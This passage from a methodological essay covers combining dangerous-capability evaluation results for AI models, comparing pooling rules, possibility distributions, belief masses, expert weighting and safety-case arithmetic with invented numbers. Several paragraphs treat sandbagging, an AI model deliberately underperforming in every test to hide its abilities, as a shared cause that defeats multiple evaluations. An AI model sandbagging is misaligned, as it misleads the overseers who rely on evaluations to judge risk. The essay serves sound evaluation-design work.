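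The usual objection is that the starting distribution is subjective. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) unintentionally shows how much that distribution can matter. In its simulation, two models had equal scores on two large tasks. On a third task of only 200 questions, the better model got 115 right and the other got 100. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, did not distinguish the models, while a hierarchical statistical model identified the better one. But the starting distribution already put the better model ahead, at 52.5% to 50%, and carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions, compared with the 200 in the task. Luettgau and colleagues answer the objection by saying that analysts have to state these assumptions openly so others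 can challenge them, which is a good defence if the developer publishes them.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* provides better evidence for pooling. It reports that hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that allowed for grouping. The paper accompanies the HiBayES software, so it is not an independent test of that software.

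In the framework, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equally if the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule needs care because a very small test produces an interval wide enough to contain almost any other, so evaluators could conclude that two models perform equally when they have too little data to tell.

Neither kind of model helps if the analyst overcounts the independent samples. Many benchmarks contain near-duplicate questions, and an AI model that fails one will tend to fail the others, so treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and found that standard methods can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At those rates, a benchmark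 of 500 prompts carries about as much information as 90 to 385 independent ones. The study covered only two small, older models and four sets of attacks, so the range may not hold elsewhere.

### Linking a score to harm

Even a well-measured score does not measure what an attacker could do with the model. The most developed attempt to link the two for AI is a six-step method from the organisation SaferAI, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The method divides a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a hospital, into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of each step of the attack and the damage if it succeeds. Most of the values for attacks without AI come from past incidents, and experts judge how a model able to solve certain benchmark tasks would change them.

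The experts estimate how likely the attacker is to complete a given step if a particular task is the hardest the model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating benchmark performance to the probability of completing the step. Each expert first estimates alone, then discusses the answers with the others and revises. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values.

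If an attack needs every step to succeed, the method multiplies the steps' probabilities of success. For example, if three steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the attack succeeds 4% of the time. A model that raises the second probability to 0.4 doubles the total to 8%, while one that raises the first to 0.6 only brings it to 4.8%. The method avoids the problem of units that Jin and colleagues describe, because each benchmark result becomes the probability of a known step in the attack. But the answer depends on experts imagining models and attacks that may not exist yet.

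To check one part of this, Murray and colleagues sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This suggests he was reading critically, but the check involved only one person and does not show that the other nine probabilities were right. The method is also slow, since one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. It leaves out some dependencies, such as the likelihood that more attackers will try once attacks start to succeed.

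As applied so far, the method would probably use none of the three sources in the invented example. Murray and colleagues avoid benchmarks made up of many small questions, such as A, because experts struggle to relate them to a real step. They consider uplift trials and red teaming, such as B and C, more comprehensive than benchmarks but too expensive and too quickly out of date. A developer can still borrow the elicitation by showing experts A's score and asking how likely each of the four levels of help would be for a model that scored this well. The answer is a probability distribution over the levels, which a combination rule needs. The experts should also write down what they would have answered without the score, since otherwise the same background opinion may be counted again with B and C.

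### How much a null result counts

B found no uplift, and someone has to decide how strongly that counts against serious help. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a real example. They calculated afterwards that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 on the core tasks, where success rates were so low that this is close to a doubling of the success rate. The trial would therefore have missed a real effect of this size about 64% of the time. If there were no effect, it would have found no significant difference at least 95% of the time. The ratio of the two is about 0.67, so someone who knew only that the result was "not significant" should cut the odds of a doubling by about a third.

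The published 95% interval for a typical laboratory task, from 0.74 to 2.62 around the estimate of 1.4, holds more information than that. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, because a doubling and a halving then lie equally far from no change. If the uncertainty on that scale roughly follows a normal curve, its standard deviation is

s = (ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) / 3.92 ≈ 0.32

A doubling lies 1.11 standard deviations above the estimate, and no change lies 1.04 below it. The curve's height at these points is 0.54 and 0.58 of its peak, so

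likelihood ratio = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

The result barely distinguishes a model that doubles novices' success from one that has no effect on it. It supports a doubling about 0.93 times as well as no change, so a developer who thought the two equally likely beforehand would now put the probability of a doubling at 48% instead of 50%. The second decimal of the ratio means little, because centring the curve on the unrounded estimate of 1.42 gives 1.03, and centring it on the middle of the interval gives 0.90.

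The null result is stronger evidence against larger effects. By the same arithmetic, it supports a tripling only about a tenth as well as it supports no change. A developer therefore can't say how reassuring a null result is until it has specified how much uplift would meet its threshold.

The calculation treats a posterior distribution as a likelihood, which is a shortcut. The interval already includes the Bayesian model's starting assumptions, so anyone who adds their own counts some prior opinion twice. Hong and colleagues used weak assumptions, which should keep the error small. The interval also reflects variation between tasks, not just chance. The trial's main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, avoids the double counting because its interval is not Bayesian. The ratio for that outcome is about 0.34, which is mild evidence against a doubling, but it rests on nine successes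 in total. Multiplying 0.34 by 0.93 would be a mistake because both figures come from the same participants.

### Four ways to write down the same results

The table gives the invented results in the four forms that the combination rules use. Probabilities and possibilities are listed in the order none, modest, serious, extreme. The masses divide one unit of support among "crossed" (serious or extreme help), "not crossed" (none or modest) and "unknown".

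| Source | Probabilities | Possibilities | Grade | Masses: crossed, not crossed, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: question benchmark | 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.2, 0.7, 1, 0.5 | serious | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
| B: novice trial | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05, 0 | 1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | none | 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| C: expert red team | 0.20, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.5, 1, 0.8, 0.4 | modest | not assigned |

The grade preserves the least information. Readers can't tell from A's grade of "serious" that its assessor gave a 40% chance to the levels below the threshold. But the assessor only had to choose a position on the scale, which may be all the evidence supports.

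Probabilities also show the size of each difference, and they make it possible to calculate a chance that the model has crossed the threshold: 60% for A, 5% for B and 40% for C. But they have to sum to one, which leaves no way to record doubt about the test itself. C's 40% could come from weeks of careful work or from a quick guess. Two decimal places are also more precise than most assessors can justify. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) advises using coarse bands, each covering an order of magnitude, where there is little data, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

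A small trial cannot support the zero in B's row. The example keeps it because assessors sometimes write a zero, and the rules handle it in very different ways.

A possibility of 1 means only that nothing counts against an outcome, and several outcomes can have it at once. Someone who knew nothing would assign 1 to every level. *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* (Dubois and Prade, 2015) describes how to build such numbers from a series of widening sets. Suppose the red team is at least 20% certain that the help is modest, 50% certain that it is modest or serious, and 60% certain that it is not extreme. Each level's possibility is one minus the certainty of the largest set that leaves it out. This gives 0.8 for serious, 0.5 for none and 0.4 for extreme, which is C's row. Experts may find these statements easier to make than exact probabilities. The resulting numbers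 show how far each level remains open, not how likely it is. If the experts meant only to rank the levels, the gaps between the numbers are meaningless and the numbers should not be multiplied.

Dubois and Prade also distinguish two ways of filling in what a source does not cover. With general knowledge, an assessor treats everything that has not been ruled out as possible. With statistical data, an assessor usually assumes that anything unobserved is impossible. Using the statistical approach in a capability evaluation would mean treating every failed task as proof of inability. B's row follows the first, more cautious approach and leaves extreme help at 0.2.

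With masses, an assessor can state ignorance explicitly. A's assessor commits 0.5 to "crossed" and leaves 0.4 open, so support for "crossed" is at least 0.5 and could be as high as 0.9. But the version in the table merges the four levels into two, so it no longer separates serious help from extreme. An assessor could instead assign masses to any of the 15 possible sets of levels, but few people could fill in 15 numbers sensibly. Murray and colleagues considered this approach for their own work and noted that it can require a lot of computation, though this isn't a problem with four levels. C has no masses because A and B, the two sources furthest apart, are enough to show how the rules handle conflict.

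The rows are compatible with one another. Dubois and Prade state that an event's probability should not exceed its possibility, and this holds for every set of levels in the table. The probabilities of crossing the threshold for A and B also fall within the ranges their masses allow. If two rules later give different verdicts, it will not be because a source contradicted itself.

### Discounting a source and recording what it shares

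Each assessor's statement has full weight in the table. A developer who doubts a source can discount its statement, which means moving it closer to "don't know". Let r be the source's reliability, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (fully trusted), and suppose A gets 0.6 because some of its questions may have leaked into the model's training data.

With masses, the developer multiplies the committed support by r and moves the rest to "unknown", so A becomes 0.30, 0.06 and 0.64. With possibilities, the developer raises any value below 1 − r to 1 − r, so A becomes 0.4, 0.7, 1 and 0.5. Only the value for "none" changes. A grade can't be partly reliable, so the developer has to drop it, give it less weight or widen it to a range.

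Ignorance is hard to express in probabilities because no distribution represents it. The usual substitute is to mix in an even spread over the outcomes. A becomes 0.16, 0.28, 0.37 and 0.19, and its chance of a crossed threshold falls from 60% to 56%. The same mixing raises B's chance from 5% to 23%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. Some of that rise depends on how the developer divided the levels. If serious and extreme had been a single level, leaving three in total, the even spread would have put a third of its weight above the threshold instead of half.

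When the direction of an error is known, the developer should correct the estimate rather than discount the source. If an AI judge scores 18 points too high, the developer should subtract 18 points. If a trial's participants got less out of the model than an attacker would, the developer should raise the estimate. Discounting makes the source less informative, and the evidence that remains is still biased. The reliability figure r is also hard to justify, because dangerous-capability evaluations have almost no record of outcomes to check it against. At a minimum, the developer should set r before seeing the result.

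Dependence between sources needs its own record, because a row describing one source can't show it. For each pair, the developer can note whether the two sources used the same model version, prompts and tools, had overlapping questions or staff, and made the same assumptions about the attacker. If n sources are equally precise and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources, so three sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones.

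When the shared cause is known, Murray and colleagues recommend including it directly in the statistical model, as a factor that affects several steps at once. Sandbagging, where an AI model deliberately underperforms, is a natural candidate. Suppose, again with invented rates, that each of three evaluations independently misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, so all three miss it 0.8% of the time. Now add a 10% chance that the model sandbags in every test and goes undetected. The chance that all three miss it rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008, or about 11%. Almost all of that comes from the shared cause, so a fourth evaluation with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

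## Combining results with probabilities

In the invented example, the three evaluations put the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at 60%, 5% and 40%. Three standard rules can each combine these figures into a single probability. The linear pool takes the weighted average of the sources' probabilities and gives 35%. The logarithmic pool takes their weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, and gives 25%. Bayesian updating multiplies the evidence from each source and combines it with a prior, the probabilities an assessor held before seeing any results, and gives 11%. The table uses equal weights for the sources and a uniform prior, which treats all four levels of help as equally likely.

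| Rule | None | Modest | Serious | Extreme | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bayesian product | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

The results differ because the rules are meant for different situations. Lohn separates adding new evidence from reconciling different views of the same evidence. If each evaluation supplies evidence that the others lack, the developer should multiply. If three assessors have read the same test reports and disagree about what they mean, the developer should take some kind of average. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that linear pooling makes sense as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. They think geometric and multiplicative pooling can be used to find the truth, and that the choice between them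 depends on what information the opinions are based on.

### Multiplying separate evidence

Bayes' rule takes the prior probability of each level h and multiplies it by a likelihood from each source, which is how probable that source's result would be if h were the true level:

P(h | A, B, C) ∝ P(h) × L_A(h) × L_B(h) × L_C(h)

The sign ∝ means the products still have to be rescaled to sum to one. Multiplying is correct if the sources are independent once the true level is known. For a model that gives serious help, for example, a high benchmark score must not make a positive trial more likely.

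The assessors in the example reported probabilities, not likelihoods. Each probability already includes the assessor's prior, so simply multiplying the three would count the prior three times. Dividing out the two extra copies gives

P(h | A, B, C) ∝ P_A(h) × P_B(h) × P_C(h) / P(h)²

With a uniform prior, the division changes nothing. The product is 0.012 for no help, 0.042 for modest help, and 0.45 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.00675 for serious help. It is zero for extreme help because B's probability for that level is zero, which makes the product zero whatever the other probabilities are. The products add up to 0.06075, so the combined probability of serious help is 0.00675 / 0.06075, or 11%.

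A different prior changes the combined probability, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Suppose all three assessors had started with 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the four levels, which puts the initial chance of a crossed threshold at 30% instead of 50%. Combining the same three reports then gives a 24% chance, more than double the earlier figure. The lower prior gives a higher result because A's evidence must have been stronger to raise the probability from 30% to 60% than from 50% to 60%. If the assessors had instead ignored their priors and reported only how well each level explained the result, the developer would multiply by the prior once and get 7%. A developer therefore has to ask assessors what they believed both before and after the test.

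The effect is larger for rare events. Lohn imagines two experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If their evidence is independent, Bayes' theorem gives 4.2%, which is lower than either estimate. Dempster's rule for belief functions gives the same figure when neither expert admits any ignorance. But the calculation assumes a prior of 50%, so both reports count as evidence against a catastrophe. If the experts had started at 1%, both reports would count as evidence for a catastrophe, and the combined probability would be about 81%.

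Two sources that agree can also justify more confidence than either one alone. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), a survey of pooling rules, discusses a doctor who is 97% sure of a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of the same dose. Intuitively, this should make the doctor more confident, but any average would fall between 96% and 97%. Multiplying the two doctors' odds, with an even prior, gives 99.9%. That figure is justified only if the doctors relied on separate evidence. If both looked up the dose in the same handbook, a misprint would mislead them both.

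### How overlap makes the product overconfident

Suppose three people read A's benchmark score and each reports A's probabilities. Multiplying their reports as if they were independent raises the chance of a crossed threshold from 60% to 77%, and ten readers would raise it to 98%, although the model has taken only one test. The same error can also make a model look safer than it is. In the previous section's example of a model that may underperform in every test, treating the tests as independent would put the chance that all three miss a dangerous model at 0.8% instead of about 11%.

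*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. A language model that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling these correlations is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. The paper adds that estimating the correlations can introduce so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose of modelling them. The three evaluations in the example have only three pairs, so a developer can at least discuss each one.

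### The linear pool

The linear pool gives each source a weight w, with the weights summing to one:

P(h) = w_A P_A(h) + w_B P_B(h) + w_C P_C(h)

With equal weights, the chance of a crossed threshold is (0.60 + 0.05 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.35. Another way to justify the rule is to assume that exactly one assessor is right and treat each weight as the probability that it is that assessor. Bayesian model averaging, which climate scientists and epidemiologists use to combine forecasts from several models, works this way, giving more weight to models that have predicted better. Jackson and colleagues favour this kind of averaging for AI risk, partly because divergence between models shows which assumptions matter most.

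Elkin and Pettigrew list several attractive properties of the linear pool. If all the sources agree on a probability, the pool keeps it. The result never falls outside the range of the sources' estimates. The pooled probability of an event also depends only on the probabilities the sources gave that event, so a developer who cares only about the threshold doesn't need to know how each assessor divided the remaining probability between serious and extreme help. Elkin and Pettigrew also report a theorem that the linear pool is the only rule that both preserves agreement on every event and depends only on the probabilities of the event in question.

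But preserving agreement is not always desirable. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, describes two members of a central bank committee considering whether a rise in interest rates would have only a limited effect on both the labour market and real estate. Laura, a labour specialist, puts the chance of a limited effect at 90% for labour and 10% for real estate. Ray, a real estate specialist, gives the reverse. Each therefore puts the chance of a limited effect on both sectors at 9%, and the linear pool also gives 9%, whatever weights the two forecasts receive.

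This agreement is spurious because each member reaches 9% through a low estimate that the other rejects. If the committee followed each specialist in their own field and treated the two sectors as independent, it would get 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The pool also creates a dependence between the sectors that neither member believes in. With equal weights, it gives 50% for each sector but 9% for both, while independent events with those probabilities would occur together 25% of the time.

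A capability threshold that requires two skills can produce the same error. Suppose a model crosses the threshold only if it can help both to design a pathogen and to produce it. A computational biologist may be confident that the model can help with design but doubtful about production, and a laboratory scientist may think the opposite. If the developer asks only whether the model has crossed the threshold, both will give a low probability, and the linear pool will also be low. Asking about each skill separately would reveal the disagreement. Hill also objects that most pooling rules give a person the same weight on every issue, even though their expertise may vary. He proposes a rule under which people set aside the judgements they hold less confidently until the rest are compatible. This could give the biologist more influence over design and the laboratory scientist more influence over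 production, but someone would still have to judge how confident each should be.

### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool multiplies the sources' probabilities after raising each one to the power of its weight:

P(h) ∝ P_A(h)^w_A × P_B(h)^w_B × P_C(h)^w_C

With equal weights, this is the cube root of the product of the three probabilities. In the example, the cube roots are 0.229 for no help, 0.348 for modest help, 0.189 for serious help and zero for extreme help. They add up to 0.766, so the probability of serious help is 0.189/0.766, or 25%. This is lower than the linear pool's result because a very small probability from one source, such as B's 0.05 for serious help, pulls the geometric mean down more than the arithmetic mean. B's zero for extreme help removes that level entirely.

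The logarithmic pool would not preserve the spurious agreement in Hill's example. With equal weights, pooling the probabilities of the four combinations of effects on the two sectors gives 25% for a limited effect on both, which is the product of the 50% it gives for each sector separately. This is still far from 81% because the pool ignores who knows more about which sector.

A weakness of the logarithmic pool is that its result depends on how finely the assessors divide the outcomes. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of two forecasters who both put the chance of a dry day at one half but disagree about how likely light and heavy rain are. Logarithmically pooling their probabilities for all three outcomes raises the chance of a dry day to slightly above one half. In the invented example, merging the four levels into "crossed" and "not crossed" before pooling raises the logarithmic pool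 from 25% to 27%, lowers the Bayesian product from 11% to 5%, and leaves the linear pool at 35%.

Merging levels changes the product so much because it treats different opinions as agreement. A gives 30% to modest help and B gives 60% to no help. With four levels, these are competing answers, but with two they both support "not crossed", and multiplying them strengthens that answer. The developer should therefore choose the levels before seeing the results and not merge levels that the evaluations can distinguish.

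Full Bayesian reasoning about other people's opinions is more demanding than any of these rules. A developer would treat each report as data and ask how likely that assessor would be to say 40% if the model had crossed the threshold and if it had not. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, identify conditions under which this reasoning gives the same answer as the logarithmic pool. They call these conditions, which include everyone starting with the same prior, restrictive.

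### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose the three assessors have already given their probabilities when a fourth result arrives that everyone can see. This result is twice as likely for a model that has crossed the threshold as for one that has not. The developer can pool the three old probabilities and then update the pooled probability, or ask each assessor to update and then pool the new probabilities. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both procedures give the same answer. The table shows each procedure's probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

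| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bayesian product, uniform prior | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The logarithmic pool passes because its weights sum to one. If all three assessors multiply their probabilities by the same likelihood L, the pool contains L^w_A × L^w_B × L^w_C, which equals L. The plain product contains L three times, so it counts one new result as three. To avoid this, the developer has to combine the separate evidence first and then add the shared result once.

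Elkin and Pettigrew define the property for a narrower case, in which everyone learns for certain that some proposition is true. The plain product also has the property in that case, because learning a proposition multiplies each outcome's probability by either one or zero, and repeating that changes nothing. The difference between the two definitions matters here because evaluation results rarely rule outcomes in or out with certainty.

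External Bayesianity is a different property from order independence, although Lohn's brief describes it as meaning that the order in which experts are combined does not matter. Both pools give the same answer in any order if the developer combines all the sources at once with fixed weights. The order matters if the developer combines them in pairs with equal weights each time, because the last source to join then gets half the total weight. With the linear pool, combining A with B and then adding C gives 36%, while leaving B until last gives 27.5%. The logarithmic pool gives 27% and 17% for the same two orders. The Bayesian product gives the same answer in any order, but it fails the test in the table.

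Madansky proved in 1964 that a linear pool with fixed weights is not externally Bayesian in general unless one source has all the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew don't think this is a serious defect. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, one of whom thought it very likely that a certain horse won yesterday, while the other thought it very unlikely. When the newspaper reports that the horse won, the first has earned more trust, so the weights should change. Raiffa showed that if the weights change in proportion to the probability each source gave to the new evidence, the linear pool gives the same answer whether the opinions are updated before or after pooling. In the example, A's weight would rise from 33% to about 40% and B's would fall to 26%, because A had thought a result typical of dangerous models more likely than B had. Pooling the updated opinions with these weights gives 52%, the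 same as updating the pool.

This answer suits assessors who made real predictions. It is less convincing when their probabilities differ because they interpreted the same transcript differently, since one more result is only weak evidence of who reads transcripts well. The logarithmic pool is then more practical, because nobody has to revise the weights whenever new information arrives.

Elkin and Pettigrew report that no rule that returns a single probability can both be externally Bayesian and always stay within the range of the sources' estimates. One alternative is to keep the whole range. In the example, the combined judgement would be that the chance that the threshold has been crossed is between 5% and 60%, or between about 10% and 75% after the fourth result. This keeps the disagreement visible, but one extreme source can make the range too wide to be useful. The survey mentions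 that an expert who knows the rule could submit an extreme number to distort the result, and says it is far from clear how a weighting system for such ranges should work.

### Between averaging and multiplying

Real evaluations usually share some evidence but not all of it. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a family of multiplicative rules that covers these intermediate cases. Each rule raises the sources' probabilities to powers and multiplies the results, and the powers can add up to any positive number. With three equally weighted sources and a uniform prior, a total of 1 gives the logarithmic pool and a total of 3 gives the Bayesian product.

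The total should fall from 3 towards 1 as the sources overlap more. By the previous section's formula, three sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. Each source then gets a power of 1/2, and the chance of a crossed threshold in the example is 21%. This figure is approximate because this use of the formula is exact only for errors that follow normal curves, and the levels of help don't. Still, with a uniform prior, the answer stays between 11% and 25% however much the sources overlap. The linear pool averages differently, and no correlation in this formula would produce its 35%.

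Forecasters make a similar adjustment called extremising. They pool several forecasts and then push the result away from an even chance, for example by raising the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1. They do this because a forecaster with only part of the evidence sensibly stays close to an even chance, while someone with all of it could be more confident. According to the lecture slides *Aggregating Forecasts*, this is justified when the forecasters bring different evidence, but not when they all rely on the same evidence. The slides cite a 2014 comparison of pooling methods by Satopää and colleagues, in which extremising the geometric mean of the odds made forecasts more accurate.

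With a uniform prior, extremising the logarithmic pool is the same as increasing the sum of the powers. Setting d to 1.5 gives the 21% just calculated, and 3 gives the Bayesian product. Forecasters can choose d by checking which value would have worked best on hundreds of questions whose answers they now know. Capability evaluators have no such record, so their choice of d is a guess about how much the sources overlap.

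Extremising also assumes that 50% is the neutral point. In the example, it makes the model look safer because the pool was already below 50%. That would be a mistake for a dangerous capability that was initially thought very unlikely. Lohn's two experts, at 15% and 20%, have a logarithmic pool of about 17%, which extremising would reduce further. But if they started from 1%, their evidence points to a probability much higher than 17%. Extremising should move the pooled probability away from the initial probability.

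### Weighting sources by past performance

The weights can matter as much as the pooling rule. In the linear pool, weights of 60% for A, 10% for B and 30% for C give a 49% chance that the threshold has been crossed. Swapping the weights of A and B lowers that chance to 21%. A developer who sets the weights after seeing the results therefore has a lot of control over the verdict.

Roger Cooke's classical model, described in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), weights experts by their performance on a test. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each quantity, an expert gives three percentiles, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th. The true value should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and the 50th 45% of the time, and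 so on.

A calibration score measures how well the answers fit these proportions. Suppose an expert answers ten independent seed questions and the true value falls between the expert's 5th and 95th percentiles only five times. A perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 600 attempts, so the score would be very low. An information score rewards narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could avoid missing the true values by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The model combines the two scores into a weight for each expert, then uses the weights to pool the experts' distributions for the questions of interest.

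Hanea and Nane report that equal weights often do as well as performance weights when the aim is a good central estimate. Performance weights do better when the aim is to represent uncertainty. That is more useful for a threshold decision, because the developer wants to know how likely the upper levels of help are. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that some specialists in expert judgement consider performance weighting inappropriate. It assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions of interest. A more modest benefit is that the experts and organisers commit to the weighting method before they know which answers it will favour.

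### What could test the assessors of AI models

The classical model would score the people who turn evaluation results into probabilities, not the evaluations themselves. It scores them on seed questions, which have checkable answers. Nobody can check whether an AI model would have given an attacker serious help, so the seed questions must ask about something else. Hanea and Nane prefer questions that ask participants to predict results on the same subject that will appear soon after the exercise. Their next choices are questions about existing results on the same subject that the participants don't know, and predictions on a neighbouring subject. They treat existing results on a neighbouring subject as a last resort.

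A forthcoming uplift trial would make one of the best questions for weighting assessors. Before the results are known, each assessor could give percentiles for the success rates with and without the model. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues would have been an informative question, because both groups did much worse than forecasters had expected. It would have reduced the weight of assessors who had given high probabilities to large uplift, and of those who were very sure of a high success rate in either group.

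Assessors could also predict unpublished results from older models, such as how many real software flaws a model found, or how much its score changed when evaluators gave it better tools. The second is especially useful because it tests whether an assessor can judge how much an evaluation missed. The questions should take the same form as the question of interest. Hanea and Nane mention studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. They also recommend a balanced set of questions when a topic covers several disciplines. A panel on biological weapons would need questions about both laboratory work and language models, or could perhaps be split into a separate panel for each.

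Such questions can show who predicts test results well, but not who correctly judges what those results mean for a real attack. If a model hides its abilities in every test, the assessors who trust the results will predict the next test best and gain the most weight. Last year's questions may also favour people who understood last year's models. A developer could reduce these problems by including questions about real incidents and about models that evaluators at first underestimated. Until there are enough such cases, small differences in calibration should not produce large differences in weight.

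Performance weights also don't solve the wider problem of combining different kinds of evidence, because seed questions help only with expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues distinguish expert judgement from experimental data, including benchmarks, and from historical records, and say there is still no principled way to combine the three.

### Claims that must all be true

The rules so far combine several statements about the same question. By contrast, a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe) often depends on several claims that must all be true, so averaging confidence in them is a mistake. If three such claims have probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the average is 0.77, but the chance that all three are true is at most 0.6, the probability of the least likely claim.

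*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. This part covers the claim that if an AI system enabled a new type of attack, people would detect the attack and take the system offline within seven days. Seven components need probabilities: three claims supported directly by evidence, and four side-claims that the steps of the argument hold. Assurance 2.0 requires assessors to check that the argument is logically sound before they assign probabilities.

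The method offers two ways to combine them. The product method multiplies the probabilities, which is correct if the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each component is false and subtracts the total from one. If all seven components have the same probability p, reaching 95% confidence overall requires

Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

Sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

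Either way, each component needs a probability of about 99.3%, because the total doubt can be at most 5 percentage points, which leaves about 0.7 points for each. A full safety case has many more components. One with 20 would need about 99.7% for each, and few judgements about AI models could justify that much confidence.

The methods can give quite different results when the components are less certain. In another illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the three evidence-based claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 and made the side-claims uncertain too. The product was about 0.2. The doubts added up to more than one, so the other method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

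Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only the product needs it. The sum of doubts gives a lower limit that holds however the claims are related, because the chance that at least one claim fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. For the three claims with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the lower limit is 0.3, the product is 0.43 and the upper limit is 0.6. A developer who doesn't know how the claims are related can say only that the probability of all three being true lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

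If the claims tend to be true or false together, the chance that all of them are true is higher than the product of their probabilities. In a safety case, using the product is cautious because it understates the chance that the system is safe. In a model of an attack, it is dangerous because it understates the chance that the attack succeeds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack needs two steps and that the AI model is equally likely to be strong or weak at hacking. A strong model completes each step 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. Each step therefore succeeds 50% of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true chance that both steps succeed is 41%, because a model that completes the first step is probably strong and will probably complete the second.

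Barrett and colleagues note that the very high requirement comes partly from the structure of the argument. If several arguments support the same claim, any one of them may be enough. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is 4%. Independence is again the difficulty when the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a model that deliberately underperformed could make both arguments fail.

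Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that reliable absolute figures will often be achievable, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether practical methods can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks require. They still recommend the exercise because looking for doubts improves the safety case, and the arithmetic is simple enough for executives to check by hand. A confidence of 0.2 means a 20% chance that the argument adequately supports its claim. Since a system can be safe even when the argument for its safety fails, this doesn't imply an 80% chance that the system is dangerous.

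## Combining grades on an ordered scale

Pooling probabilities requires numbers that assessors can't always supply. A red team may be confident that a model gives modest rather than serious help, yet have no basis for choosing between a 20% and a 30% chance of serious help. It can defend only a grade on an ordered scale, where extreme help is worse than serious help and serious help is worse than modest help, but nobody has established by how much. In the invented example, source A reports serious help, B reports none and C reports modest help.

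*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) summarises the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales by the operations they support. A nominal scale, such as kinds of fruit, shows only whether two items are the same. An ordinal scale, such as school grades, also ranks them. An interval scale, such as temperature, also has meaningful differences, and a ratio scale, such as weight, has meaningful ratios as well. Probabilities are on a ratio scale, but the four levels of help are on an ordinal one, so adding, averaging or multiplying the levels has no defined meaning.

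### Why an average of grades depends on the codes

Developers can still average grades by giving them numbers. If the grades none, modest and serious are coded as 0, 1 and 2, the mean of the three grades in the example is 1, or modest. If they are coded as 0, 1 and 10, the mean is 3.67, which is between modest and serious. Both codings keep the grades in the right order, and the evaluations give no reason to prefer one over the other. The median is modest under both.

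The choice of codes can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose all three sources grade a second model as modest. The two models tie with codes of 0, 1 and 2. The first model looks more dangerous with codes of 0, 1 and 10, and the second does with 0, 5 and 6.

Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, give a formal test for rules that avoid this problem. Let φ be any recoding that preserves the order of the grades. A rule F passes if recoding the grades and then combining them gives the same result as combining them and then recoding:

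F(φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ)) = φ(F(x₁, …, xₙ))

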